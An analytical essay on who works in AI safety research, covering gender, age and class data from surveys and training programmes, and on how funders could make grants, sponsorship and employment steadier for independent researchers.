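*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 people who do technical research on making AI systems act as intended. Most were under 30, and 84% were men. The paper also gives a ratio of about nine men to one woman, which fits the 84% figure if roughly 9% were women and the other 7% were non-binary or gave no answer.

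A sample of 125 is large for such a small field, about a fifth of the 600 technical staff that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted a year later. But Berg and colleagues found nearly all their respondents through a post on LessWrong, an online forum whose users are mostly men, so the survey may well understate the share of women. It also leaves out governance and field-building. In the 2024 survey of effective altruism, women were more likely than men to choose careers in building organisations and communities, so they probably make up a larger share of AI safety as a whole than of its technical research.

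MATS has records on many more people. *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers its four intakes from winter 2024–25 to summer 2026, during which women rose from 24% to 31% of the applicants who gave their gender. MATS had 4.6 male applicants for every woman a year before the first of these intakes, and 2.1 by summer 2026. But the gender figures include only about 62% of the summer 2026 applicants, and the true share of women could be several points higher or lower if men and women left the question blank at different rates.

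Selection by mentors changes the gender balance very little. Across the four intakes combined, mentors judged 8.2% of the men and 7.8% of the women good enough for an offer.

The figures are similar at ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine learning skills for AI safety. Seven of the 26 people who finished its May–June 2026 round were women. The previous round had 10 women out of 29, and the one before that had 6 out of 27, as ARENA reported at the time. Across the three rounds, 23 out of 82 were women, or 28%.

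Computing as a whole has few women too. Women made up 14% of UK software developers in 2018 (Chue Hong, Cohen and Jay, 2021, *Understanding Equity, Diversity and Inclusion Challenges Within the Research Software Community*). They made up 26% of new AI hires in the US in 2025, according to LinkedIn data published by WomenTech Network. For "Member of Technical Staff", a common title for researchers and engineers at AI companies, the share was 18%. Women hold just over 28% of science and technology jobs overall (World Economic Forum, 2025).

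| Group | Date | People counted | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers, Berg and colleagues | 2024 | About 125 | 9% to 16% |
| Effective altruism survey | 2024 | 1,916 | 26% |
| MATS applicants who gave their gender | Summer 2026 | 1,373 | 31% |
| ARENA participants, three rounds | To June 2026 | 82 | 28% |
| UK software developers, Chue Hong and colleagues | 2018 | – | 14% |
| New US AI hires, WomenTech Network | 2025 | – | 26% |
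| US hires as Member of Technical Staff, WomenTech Network | 2025 | – | 18% |

The share of women among people now trying to enter AI safety is therefore at least as high as among the people the AI industry is hiring. Among researchers already in the field in 2024, the share was apparently lower than among those industry hires.

### Age, ethnicity, country and class

People in the field tend to be young. In ARENA's January 2026 round, the great majority of participants were in their mid-twenties to early thirties. The median respondent to the effective altruism survey was 31 and had first got involved at 24.

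In that survey, 75% of respondents were White. MATS records its applicants' race but considers the results hard to interpret, because most groups are small and many applicants in the winter 2025–26 intake left the question blank. The demographics of computing are a less obvious explanation for the field's ethnic mix than for its gender mix. In the UK, people from ethnic minorities made up 21% of software developers in 2018, compared with 12% of all workers, according to Chue Hong and colleagues. The effective altruism survey covers many countries, so its 75% isn't directly comparable with these UK figures.

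There is no good breakdown of the field by country. ARENA's latest participants came from the UK, the EU, the US, Canada, India and Argentina, and SPAR's remote mentees came from many more countries, but where participants come from doesn't show where they later find paid work.

In the winter 2025–26 intake, 64% of MATS applicants had reached master's or doctoral level and 2% had not been to college, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* MATS does not require a degree, so these figures reflect who thinks it is worth applying.

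There seem to be no public figures on how many people in AI safety have children, how much they have saved, or what their parents did for a living. A reader of the effective altruism survey suggested that it ask about income and financial security, arguing that advice to take career risks means something different to people without savings. The organisers agreed that this would be interesting.

### Hobbhahn's claim

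In 2023 Hobbhahn argued that the AI safety field needed more employers. He regarded independent research as a temporary solution for a small group of people, with a "huge selection bias". He thought almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk. In his experience women were more reluctant than men, though he called this anecdotal and said he had not looked into it in detail. He also warned that he was biased, having just founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation of the kind he was recommending.

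The claim about families fits the earlier sections on leave, insurance and moving for short posts, as well as Cameron Holmes's refusal to consider grants, but there is no direct data on it. Most of the researchers in the 2024 survey were under 30, and a group that young would include few parents even if every post were permanent. Insecurity may also be one reason the group is so young, and surveys of the people who stayed can't separate these explanations.

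Hobbhahn probably overstated the point about experienced people, at least for shorter commitments. Seven participants in ARENA's January 2026 round had worked as software engineers for a year or more, and ARENA describes many of them as making a mid-career change. However, the programme lasts five weeks and provides accommodation, so it is a much smaller risk than a year on a grant, and some people can use annual leave to attend.

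His claim about women is easier to test because there is more data. Women make up a larger share of MATS applicants than of new AI hires, even though MATS is a twelve-week fellowship with no job at the end and many of the new hires presumably got permanent jobs with benefits. If insecurity were the main deterrent, one would expect few women to apply to MATS.

That doesn't refute his claim, which was about working alone, because a fellowship offers a cohort, a mentor and often housing. Women might apply to fellowships as readily as men and then leave when the next step is a personal grant. This would produce the pattern in the table, with about 28% women among trainees and perhaps 10% among established researchers.

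The same pattern would appear if the field had started out more male. Suppose women were 10% of the 300 technical researchers in 2022 and 28% of the next 300 to join. They would make up 19% of the 600, even if no woman had left early. Mentors have usually been in the field longest, and MATS had 12 male mentors for every female mentor in winter 2023–24, which fits this explanation.

When asked whether men made up a larger share of experienced respondents than of newcomers in their survey, Berg and colleagues said they saw no major difference overall. The sample included between 12 and 20 women, so they could have detected only a very large difference.

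### Computing, universities and people one knows

The low share of women in computing explains most of the gender gap in AI safety. MATS estimates that women make up about 20% of software engineers and physicists and 40% of mathematicians. If a fifth of people with the right technical background are women, a random sample of 125 researchers would include about 25 women. The 2024 survey found 12 to 20, so job insecurity, LessWrong, the field's culture and all other factors would together account for a shortfall of 5 to 13.

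Job insecurity also looks like a weak explanation for the low share of women when we compare whole professions. Software companies mostly offer permanent, well-paid jobs but employ few women. British universities employ many researchers on fixed-term contracts, and 46% of their academics are women. Within a profession, women may still avoid the least secure jobs.

AI safety trainees closely resemble members of the effective altruism movement in gender and age. ARENA advertises mainly on the 80,000 Hours job board, in established AI safety channels and to its own mailing list, because it wants applicants who already know something about the subject. People recruited this way will tend to resemble those already in the field, whatever contract they get.

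Almost 30% of survey respondents who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. The organisers attribute this partly to heavier recruitment at those universities. Students from well-off families are over-represented there, so recruiting at universities like Oxford and Harvard creates a class imbalance in the field years before people apply for grants.

An elite degree can also help later. The economists Bai and Esche found that graduates of Ivy League colleges and a few similar universities were twice as likely as other applicants to get into a top-ten graduate programme. The name of the university mattered more than the measures of individual achievement they examined. They could not rule out that admissions committees were using this information fairly, since these students had already passed a tough selection at 18. Fair or not, it puts a strong student from an obscure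 university at a disadvantage, because the committee has less reason to assume that students from her university, including her, are good.

A place at MATS may work in much the same way. MATS reports that in a 2025 survey of its alumni, 32 people credited the fellowship with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. More successful alumni were probably more willing to respond. Still, the résumé, the connections and the reference help mainly because other people recognise them.

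Knowing a candidate personally also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for his team, told Transformer that he has to vet strangers, but with someone he already knows "it's just so much easier". The article, *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. A newcomer in Warsaw would lack these connections, and even ten years of savings would do little to help them get in.

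The explanations based on references and location overlap with job insecurity, because people with savings can more easily afford to do the unpaid research that leads to a reference from someone in AI safety, or to spend a few months in Berkeley meeting grantmakers. An analysis that controlled for references and location would therefore leave out part of the effect of having savings.

Job insecurity probably explains little of the gender gap among people entering the field, and perhaps some of the gap among those who stay. It could have a much larger effect on how many people in the field have children or can go six months without pay, but nobody has counted them.

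### Family money in other fields

Since AI safety has no figures on class, the best available evidence is from other careers with a long or risky start.

In *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty*, Morgan, LaBerge, Larremore and colleagues (2022) surveyed 7,204 US tenure-track academics. About 22% had a parent with a PhD, and the rate was nearly twice as high at prestigious universities as at others. The researchers estimate that academics are up to 25 times more likely than the general population to have a parent with a PhD.

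Money is only one possible reason. A parent with a PhD can help pay the rent in a bad month, but can also explain which supervisor to avoid and treat six years of study as normal. AI safety has plenty of similar unwritten knowledge, such as which fund takes unusual applications or how much to ask for. If this knowledge matters more than money, larger grants will change who enters the field less than their supporters hope.

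The creative industries look more like AI safety, with short contracts, unpaid first jobs and many freelancers. *Panic!* (Brook, O'Brien and Taylor, 2018) found that people from working-class families held about 18% of British jobs in music, performing and visual arts, compared with roughly a third of jobs across the workforce. Insecurity can't be the whole explanation for this gap, although the gap is often taken as proof that insecure work keeps poorer people out. In publishing, where far more people have ordinary salaried jobs, the share was even lower, at about 13%. *There was no golden age*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, found that the class advantage was similar among people who had started decades earlier.

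Starting a business is another risk that family money might make easier to take. Hurst and Lusardi (2004), in *Liquidity Constraints, Household Wealth, and Entrepreneurship*, found that American households were about equally likely to start one across most of the range of wealth, with a clear rise only among the richest 5%. They also found that people who would later inherit money were already more likely to start a business before they received it, which suggests that something about their families mattered besides the cash.

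This is fairly strong evidence against the simple view that savings decide who takes risks. It applies only partly to independent researchers, because many small businesses bring in money within weeks and their owners can often keep another job. A researcher whose funding is not renewed has no customers to provide an income. A French reform, described below, is closer to her situation because it changed what happened to people if their venture failed.

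Together, these studies suggest that people from well-off or highly educated families would be over-represented in AI safety even if every post were permanent. We can't estimate from them how much short grants worsen the imbalance.

### Arguments that the selection does little harm

Some people in the field think a few exceptional researchers will do most of the valuable work. If so, it hardly matters whether the average applicant can afford to try, as long as those few can enter it.

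Hobbhahn replied that nobody can reliably identify exceptional people in advance, and that even they get more done with a team. The weak link between MATS applications and mentors' later ratings supports his first point. Arbitrary barriers also do more harm when talent is very unequally distributed. Suppose ten people in a pool of 1,000 would produce half of the useful work, and lack of savings keeps out 30% of the pool regardless of ability. On average, three of the ten would never start, and the field would lose the roughly 15% of useful work they would have done. If everyone were equally productive, the field could replace the people kept out with others from the waiting list and lose almost nothing.

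The argument is stronger for people whose talent is already obvious. An AI company can pay them enough to solve most money problems, and some funder will probably support them too. The field mainly loses people who would have become exceptional after a year or two of practice.

Another view is that insecurity selects for commitment. Giving up a salary to work on AI safety gives funders evidence of commitment that an enthusiastic application doesn't. This evidence matters more in AI safety than in most fields because the same skills are very valuable to companies building more powerful AI. ARENA selects participants partly on how likely they are to work on safety rather than general AI development, and it welcomed its latest participants as people "ready to take calculated risks".

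This is partly true, but the sacrifice also depends on what else a person has. Someone with $200,000 in savings can give up a year's pay and lose some comfort, while someone with $5,000 and a child might lose their home. A funder that treats either person's refusal to give up the pay as a lack of commitment will select partly for wealth.

The French evidence also counts against it. In 2002 France began letting unemployed people who started a business keep their right to benefits if it failed. *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (Hombert, Schoar, Sraer and colleagues, 2020) found that the change led more people to start firms, and that the new firms grew and survived about as well as earlier ones. The study measured business results, though, so it doesn't address a funder's fear that people will do well and then leave for a company the funder distrusts.

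A third argument is that grants support people whom employers reject, so replacing grants with jobs could make the field narrower. MATS reports that after the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors thought 77% of the fellows they assessed could produce a paper for a top conference within a year, but only 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team. A grant may be the only way to continue for the many fellows who seemed capable of good research but unlikely to find an employer. Funding was also one of the two biggest obstacles that fellows still saw after the programme.

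This seems right, and it is a good reason to keep personal grants. Employers have biases of their own, and they often want people who have references and work permits and can contribute at once. But grants help only those who can afford the unfunded gaps between them. Hobbhahn guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places, depending on how much training one counts. If so, there would be enough capable people for both more jobs and more grants. He based this guess on his own hiring and on rejections he had seen elsewhere, and admitted that he had no solid method.

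### Whether a more varied field makes better decisions

The evidence is mixed on whether widening access would also improve the research, as people who want to widen it often say. Chue Hong and colleagues cite work in which mixed-gender groups produced higher-quality science than less mixed groups. They also cite a study of more than 20 years of scientific papers, in which collaborations between different places could lead to more citations and publication in better-known journals. But people in very diverse teams sometimes report lower well-being, and a review of cultural diversity found both benefits and drawbacks. Chue Hong and colleagues conclude that the result depends a good deal on how well the team is managed.

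Most of the favourable findings are correlations, and they may arise because good researchers find it easier to attract collaborators from elsewhere. Citations are also a poor measure of whether researchers choose the right problems and notice mistakes early, which is what AI safety needs.

Some evidence suggests that the make-up of the field affects which problems people choose. In a survey, Berg and colleagues found that men and women differed on basic questions, including whether alignment research needs an engineering background. According to MATS, women in that survey were less likely than men to favour "controlling" AI systems and more likely to favour coexisting with them. Among 719 MATS applicants, interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers, skewed most towards men, and interest in governance skewed most towards women. The survey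 included very few women, so its findings on gender differences are less reliable than the applicant data.

A different mix of people would therefore probably produce a different mix of research. Whether that would be better depends on which topics the field now neglects. Respondents to the 2024 survey generally doubted that current work covered the plausible approaches well, and more than 55% wanted the field to draw on more disciplines.

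The more specific complaints about AI safety concern shared training and friendships. Transformer reports that researchers in language processing are frustrated that newcomers to interpretability rarely engage with mainstream academic venues and then reinvent existing methods. It also quotes a group of researchers who worry that a close community that expects AI to be dangerous may over-interpret experiments that seem to confirm this. Recruiting more women from the same student groups at the same universities would do little about either problem. An epidemiologist or a civil servant in her forties is more likely to bring different habits of checking evidence, and also more likely to have children and a mortgage.

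ARENA's latest round is a partial counterexample, because it recruited people from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics through its usual narrow channels. Twelve of the 26 participants had or were working towards a doctorate, so their level of education varied rather little.

Nobody has shown that AI safety teams with more varied backgrounds choose better projects, and showing it would be hard because people disagree about which projects were good. The case for removing financial barriers doesn't depend on this claim, because the field loses a good researcher when one leaves for lack of savings, even if she has the same views as her colleagues.

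### A comparison that would settle more

The most useful missing evidence is a comparison of applicants, grant recipients and employees who do the same kind of work and have similar experience. Each person would report their age, how many months they could live without income, whether they care for children or other relatives, and what their parents did for a living.

If Hobbhahn is right about families, grant recipients should have fewer caring duties than employees of the same age, and should have started with savings that would last longer. People who turn down grants should also have less saved than people who accept them. If computing and personal networks explain nearly everything, grant recipients and employees should be much alike, and both should differ from machine learning engineers outside AI safety. The results seem most likely to show both patterns.

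Nine of the 34 people ARENA selected for its January 2026 round couldn't attend because of personal circumstances. In the next round it was eight out of 35, although ARENA's report on that round also gives the number of offers as 30. The circumstances might have been visas, exams, better offers or a lack of childcare. Asking those 17 people why they couldn't attend would have given more direct evidence on access than demographic data on those who came.

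Applicant data still leaves out everyone who never applied. The Royal Society (2026), the UK's national academy of sciences, commissioned research in 2021 that found that researchers from Black and minority ethnic backgrounds were under-represented among applicants to its fellowships, and in 2025 it paid for an updated comparison. AI safety funders could do the same, for example by comparing their applicants with people who have finished an introductory AI safety course and said they want to work in the field.

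The size of the field limits what such a study could detect. If 15% of grant recipients and 30% of employees had children, a survey would need about 120 people in each group to have a good chance of finding the difference. If the figures were 22% and 28%, it would need over 800 in each group, which is more than all the technical staff in the field.

Applicants may also hide their circumstances if they suspect that having a baby or no savings will count against them. An outside organisation could survey applicants after the funder has decided and publish only combined results from several programmes, because a single mother would be easy to identify in the results for a group of 26.

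## Ways to make the work steadier

A three-year grant gives a researcher more time before she has to apply again, but it doesn't provide insurance or someone to cover her work while she is ill. A job at a new charity might include insurance but still end when the charity's only donor loses interest. A funder could combine most of the proposed designs, but each one costs money or reduces flexibility.

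### Grants of two to five years

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, 2024) encouraged newcomers to train as research leads, who can set an agenda and supervise others. Ryan Carey, a research lead himself, replied that the field offered such people little after their training. He said small funders could take three months or more to decide, and then paid for only one year. He wanted the Long-Term Future Fund to offer multi-year grants, and admitted that a big part of him wanted to leave AI safety for a while. That fund is now closing, so his proposal would have to go to its successor or to larger donors.

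Under a multi-year grant, the funder approves two to five years of work at once and might pay in yearly instalments. This reduces paperwork and gives researchers more time to produce results before they reapply. On a one-year grant, a researcher may have to reapply after about six months to allow for a slow decision, which leaves her half a year to produce something worth showing. On a three-year grant she has about two and a half years, long enough to try a project that might fail.

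Longer grants could also attract people who won't consider a one-year post. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, an essay prompted by interviews with senior people in AI assurance, argues that experienced professionals reasonably expect at least two years of funding, and that anything shorter rules out nearly all of them. It notes that even start-ups usually raise enough for 18 to 24 months, partly because they couldn't hire otherwise. The essay doesn't count how many people turned down shorter posts, but Cameron Holmes's refusal to consider them is consistent with its claim.

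The most familiar multi-year arrangement for newcomers is a doctorate, which according to Gleave more or less guarantees funding for three to five years. Funders within effective altruism have found it harder to promise that much. The movement's Community Building Grants programme briefly offered two-year renewals but stopped when its own funding became uncertain. To promise 50 researchers $100,000 a year for three years, a fund needs $15 million in hand or firmly pledged, compared with $5 million for one year. Many funds raise money year by year, and donors sometimes object when a fund holds on to it. Such a fund could guarantee the first year and make the other two depend on donations. The researcher would still bear the risk that donations fall short, but she wouldn't have to compete for her own funding again.

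Researchers may value longer grants less than supporters of such grants assume. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked 4,175 US professors how large a longer hypothetical grant would have to be for them to like it as much as a short one. On average, the professors would give up only about $50,000, roughly 7% of the grant, for an extra year. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began a similar exchange in 2015, with grants about 30% longer and 10% to 20% smaller. Some researchers welcomed the stability, while others feared that laboratories would have to lay people off.

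Most professors keep their salary when a grant ends, but independent researchers live on their grants. Myers and Tham found that professors who disliked risk cared more about grant length. An AI safety funder could easily test whether its applicants would accept less money per year for a longer grant by letting them choose between, say, $100,000 for one year and $90,000 a year for three.

### What the funder gives up

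A fund that commits $300,000 to one established researcher over three years can't spend the second and third years' money on a newcomer who turns out to be better. It also loses an easy way to end weak projects. Suppose it makes ten grants of $100,000 a year, and after twelve months three clearly aren't working. With one-year grants, it can decline to renew those three and spend $600,000 on other people over the next two years. If it has promised all ten researchers three years of funding and can't end a grant early, that $600,000 goes to the three weak projects.

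But the promise can allow the fund to end the grants early. If the agreement provides for a review after twelve months and three months' notice, ending the three grants costs $75,000, and the fund keeps $525,000 of the $600,000. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* recommends reviews at six and twelve months. Its model is the focused research organisation, a team that works on one problem with up to five years of secured funding and some way of catching failure early.

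A three-year grant that the funder can end after one year can still be steadier than a one-year grant, because the researcher continues unless somebody decides otherwise. Most American employees can lose their jobs at short notice, which on paper is less protection than a one-year contract, yet many people would prefer the job because they don't have to reapply for it. One critic of long grants has suggested similar grants, with monthly payments that recur by default and regular updates from the recipient.

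Reviews take grantmakers' time, but probably less than a full application round. Open Philanthropy's *Partner With Us* describes informal calls roughly every six months, which are central to its renewal decisions. If each call takes two hours including preparation, a fund with 100 recipients would spend 400 hours a year on them, or about ten weeks of one person's work.

Changes in the field are harder to plan for. In the interviews MATS Research held in late 2025, some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had changed completely in three years. Employers expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with good judgement about what to research. A fund that promised three years of pay for routine experiments could be paying for work that AI does better. It could reduce this risk by committing to the researcher and letting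 her change topic.

A researcher on a long grant may carry on with a topic when she should change it. People who apply every year have to ask whether their project is worth continuing. This matters most for people at the start of their careers, who often need to try several kinds of work. Even supporters of longer grants mostly want them for people with a track record. A one-year first grant therefore seems reasonable, provided the recipient has some help when it ends.

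### Notice and bridging money

There is good evidence from medical research that even a short funding gap drives people away. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) used US tax and census records to follow people who worked in laboratories with the NIH's main research grant, which lasts four to five years. They looked only at grants that the NIH renewed. More than a fifth of these had a gap of over 30 days between the old funding and the new.

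Every laboratory eventually got its money, but in those that relied on a single such grant, a gap made staff about 40% more likely to stop working in the US, an increase of 3 percentage points. Roughly half of those who stopped appear to have left the country. Those who stayed in American jobs earned 20% less than people in laboratories without a gap. Graduate students and postdocs were affected most, while faculty, who had university contracts, kept their jobs.

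Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, probably because people waiting for a decision don't know whether the gap will last five weeks or forever. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had already taken another job by the time the renewal came through. Bridging money therefore works best if the funder promises it before the grant runs out, and an early answer may help as much as the money.

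These effects won't be the same size in AI safety. A machine-learning engineer can find other work more easily than a laboratory technician can, so a gap might leave fewer people unemployed but push more out of the field.

Bridging a renewal that the funder has approved but not yet paid costs almost nothing, because the funder only pays part of the new grant early. Helping people whose renewal the funder refuses costs more. If a fund supports 100 researchers at $100,000 a year, refuses to renew 30 of them each year, and gives each of those 30 three more months of pay, it spends an extra $750,000, or 7.5% of what it spends on grants. The same budget would then support 93 people instead of 100.

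Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has made payments of this kind to organisations. Its *Future of Research* describes an "exit grant" of $150,000 to a group that wanted to improve how science works, equal to a year of the group's earlier funding of $300,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy made the grant because its attention had moved elsewhere and it felt unable to judge the group's work properly. A researcher can't count on a similar grant unless her grant agreement states the amount, and at least one person who knows this funder well advises largely discounting informal promises of an exit grant.

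A second funder also helps. Tham and colleagues found no effect on jobs or earnings in laboratories that had more than one of these NIH grants. An independent researcher could get similar protection from two half-sized grants that end at different times, though she would have to write twice as many applications.

### Grants that cover benefits

A funder can also ask applicants to budget for insurance, pension contributions and self-employment tax, and can then cover the total. This is the simplest option because it needs no new institution. Deciding how much to add is hard, because the cost of matching a job's benefits depends on the recipient's health.

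In the Berkeley example, a healthy 25-year-old needed a grant of $54,200 to match a $50,000 salary, and a person with a chronic illness needed $59,800. A fund with nine healthy recipients and one chronically ill recipient would spend $547,600 if it paid each person what they needed. Paying everyone $59,800 would cost $598,000. Paying everyone $54,200 would cost $542,000 but leave the ill recipient $5,600 short.

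Paying actual costs is cheaper than the generous flat rate and fairer than the low one, but it requires people to reveal private information to an organisation that will soon decide whether to renew their grants. A fund could settle the extra amount after it has approved the grant, and have staff who take no part in funding decisions check the insurance bills. A fund with only three grantmakers would struggle to keep these roles separate.

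No grant, however large, can buy disability cover that insurers refuse to sell, or a post to return to after leave.

### Which sponsors employ people

Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and administers money for a project that has no legal entity of its own. An employer of record legally employs a person who works for someone else, and so handles payroll, tax and benefits. Some sponsors also employ the researcher. Others may hold the grant and pay her as a contractor, in which case the sponsor handles the grant's accounts but she gets no sick pay.

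When Ashgro, a US charity, sponsors an AI safety project, the project legally becomes part of Ashgro and the project lead becomes its employee, according to Ashgro's *FAQs*. Ashgro accepts independent researchers who have a grant, and typically charges 5% to 10% of the project's income. The FAQs don't mention health insurance or pensions, so researchers may want to ask about both before signing.

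Other providers offer different combinations:

- Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* offers to hold a project's funds, provide contracts and enable it to pay salaries. Convergence hosts a handful of outside teams. An applicant should check whether the contract makes her an employee.
- Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* combines sponsorship with finance, recruitment and operations support. In 2023 its team of five sponsored seven projects, including Apollo Research and the forecasting group Epoch, as Rethink Priorities reported. These were mostly organisations with several staff, not individuals on grants.
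- Impact Ops helps projects that already have a legal entity or have decided to create one, according to a comment on *Announcing SparkWell*. The project itself would then normally be the employer.
- Aspiration's *Fiscal Sponsorship*, from outside AI safety, lists payroll, health, dental, vision and life insurance, and matching contributions to a workplace pension. It shows how much a sponsor can provide.

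Employment through a sponsor can also give staff legal protection against discrimination. A three-person project is too small for most US federal discrimination law to apply, but its members are probably covered if they are legally employees of a sponsor with 15 or more staff.

To employ an American on a $100,000 salary with single health coverage, a sponsor needs about $128,800. This covers the salary, $7,650 in payroll tax, $8,132 for the average employer's share of health insurance, a 4% pension contribution and a fee of 7% of the total. With the average family insurance plan, the total is about $142,500. If the funder can provide only $100,000 in total, that supports a salary of about $76,000 with single coverage. A funder could let researchers choose between this and a $100,000 contract at no extra cost, since a healthy young researcher might prefer the contract while a colleague with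 asthma and a child might prefer the lower salary with benefits.

Ashgro can work with projects in most countries, but a US charity would normally need a Polish entity or a local employer of record to give the engineer in Warsaw a Polish employment contract. An employer of record charging $600 a month would add $7,200 a year. US charity rules also forbid sponsored projects from supporting election candidates and limit their lobbying, which could constrain policy work.

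A sponsor's employee usually still loses her job when the grant ends, because the sponsor has no other money to pay her with.

### An institute for independent researchers

One proposed solution to that last problem is an institute that employs researchers. In 2022 Wagner asked whether effective altruism should have an organisation that gives people "EA Tenure" to pursue their own projects. In 2024 Carey proposed a similar institute for AI safety, modelled on an academic department. It would hire research leads without requiring them to share an agenda, provide an office and visas, and help them apply for money to pay their teams.

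Some existing institutes do part of this. Steven Byrnes mentioned Theiss, Ronin and IGDORE, "virtual research institutes" that receive grants on behalf of independent researchers and keep a percentage. He thought they might be especially useful for government grants, which involve a lot of paperwork. As he describes them, they are more like fiscal sponsors than employers with tenured staff.

The institute needs reserves to keep paying people between grants. Suppose it employs 20 researchers at a total cost of $130,000 each, and each year six of them lose a grant and take five months to find another. On average, the institute would be paying 2.5 people without outside funding at any time, which costs $325,000 a year, or 12.5% of its budget. If the researchers relied on their own savings instead, all 20 would have to save enough for five months, because none of them knows who will lose a grant.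 Pooling the risk is much cheaper, but only if researchers lose their grants at different times. If all 20 depended on one donor and that donor withdrew, five months of pay would cost nearly $1.1 million.

Job security might also change the research. In the experiment by Myers and Tham, longer grants made professors more willing to take on risky projects, but only if they had tenure. This suggests that long grants encourage risk-taking best when the researcher's job doesn't depend on the result. However, the experiment randomised grant length, not tenure, and tenured professors differ from their colleagues in many other ways. The effects were also small, as a grant 15% to 30% longer or larger would change the chance of choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

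Such an institute would find it hardest to decide whom to keep. A university department judges its members partly by their publications and the opinions of outside experts. An institute that hires people with incompatible agendas has few staff who can assess each person's work, and a donor who dislikes half of the agendas may refuse to pay for the building. If the institute gives 20 people permanent posts and five stop producing good work, it spends $650,000 a year on those five. Five-year contracts with a serious review in the fourth year would lose less money and still be far steadier than annual grants.

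### More organisations and larger ones

Hobbhahn proposed starting more organisations to address the shortage of posts. He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people a standard package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, covering pay, computing and an office. Groups could also begin with two to five people working together for six months, and disband without hard feelings if it didn't work.

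He thought that little would be lost even if more than half of these organisations failed, because many of the people involved couldn't otherwise have worked in AI safety and could apply elsewhere with more experience. He may be right about the field's losses, but for the staff, a job at an organisation that will probably close within a year or two is not much steadier than a grant. The job provides colleagues, and usually sick leave and unemployment benefit, but a parent who avoids one-year grants has little reason to prefer it.

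A new organisation of four may pay a good salary and still have nobody to cover for absent staff. Suppose 5% of staff are on long leave at any time. A group of 40 has two people away on average and can employ two extra people permanently to fill in. A group of four has 0.2 people away on average, so it usually needs no cover, but when someone takes six months' leave, it loses a quarter of its staff for that time. It could hire a temporary replacement, but few people can take over a specialised research project for six months.

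Larger employers can therefore make up for some losses that new small ones can't. They can also offer group insurance, promotion and a manager who isn't the founder. But large organisations have their own drawbacks. *Founder Toolkit*, a collection of resources for people starting AI safety projects, points to an essay on the harm done by layers of middle management to explain why existing organisations don't simply grow. And if ten groups of four merged into one group of 40, a researcher who fell out with its director would have fewer other employers to move to.

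Small groups could share some services without merging. Ten of them could use one sponsor to handle payroll, insurance and complaints, while each keeps its own research agenda. Each group would still have to find people to fill in for its research staff, although groups working on related topics might lend each other people.

### One hundred people or seventy-six

Employing one person through a sponsor costs roughly $130,000 a year. With $10 million a year, a funder can support 76 people at that rate, or 100 people at $100,000 each. Each of the 76 would have to do about 32% more useful work for the group to match the output of the 100.

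They would save some time on applications. If an application takes four weeks, and the 100 apply every year while the 76 apply every three years, the larger group does 92 person-years of research a year and the smaller group does 74. The time saved is far from enough to make up for having fewer people.

Turnover matters more. Suppose 30% of the larger group leave every year, in line with the earlier guess about renewals, and 10% of the smaller group, and newcomers replace them at once. If a newcomer does half as much as an experienced researcher in the first year and just as much afterwards, the larger group still gets more done. Gleave estimates that it typically takes around five years to become a research lead. The result changes if newcomers learn at that pace, doing a fifth as much as an experienced person in the first year, two fifths in the second, and so on up to the full amount in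 the fifth.

| What the comparison includes | 100 people at $100,000 | 76 people at $130,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people only | 100 | 76 |
| Time spent on applications | 92 | 74 |
| Applications and turnover, one year to learn | 78 | 70 |
| Applications and turnover, five years to learn | 51 | 61 |

The figures are in years of work by a fully experienced researcher. The steadier group does more work only in the last row, and only if fewer than about 18% of its members leave each year. For work that people learn quickly, such as running an established course, the funder gets more work from 100 people, even if nobody leaves the smaller group.

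The comparison also combines two changes that a funder could make separately: longer grants and extra benefits. With three-year grants of $100,000 and no extra benefits, the funder could still support 100 people. If the longer grants alone cut departures to 20% a year, those 100 people would do about 66 years' worth of work in the five-year case, which is more than the 76 people on better terms would do. Paying the extra $30,000 a head for everyone is worthwhile only if about 24% or more would otherwise leave each year despite the longer grants. That could well be true of researchers with children or an illness, but seems less likely for healthy 25-year-olds. A funder could get much of the gain by offering longer grants to everyone with a good record and benefits to those who want them.

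The model assumes that the people who leave do average work. If the 30% are mainly people whose work was disappointing, turnover does less harm than the table suggests and may even help. If they are mainly people without savings, it does at least as much harm. The model also assumes that the same people would apply under either set of terms, although two years of secure pay might attract experienced candidates who need much less time to learn.

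### The shortage of supervisors

More money for contracts won't help much if nobody has time to supervise the people it pays for. In its 23 interviews, MATS Research found that a shortage of senior people who could supervise others was a major limit on technical organisations, even when they had funding. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before quality suffers, and an organisation that grows too fast may overwhelm its senior staff. Employers respond by hiring people who need very little supervision.

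The findings summarise impressions rather than count responses, and few of the interviews concerned governance. The interviewees also had reasons to emphasise supervision, since it is more comfortable to blame the rejection of good applicants on a lack of mentors than on a lack of effort to find mentors. Still, they were describing their own organisations, and the explanation fits their heavy reliance on trusted references.

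Hobbhahn agreed that mentors were scarce but saw this as an argument for new organisations. He thought many fairly junior people would make good mentors, especially if they had managed staff elsewhere, while senior researchers at large companies have little reason to take on many newcomers. People learn to supervise by doing it, and their mistakes while learning leave their first few employees with months of badly chosen work.

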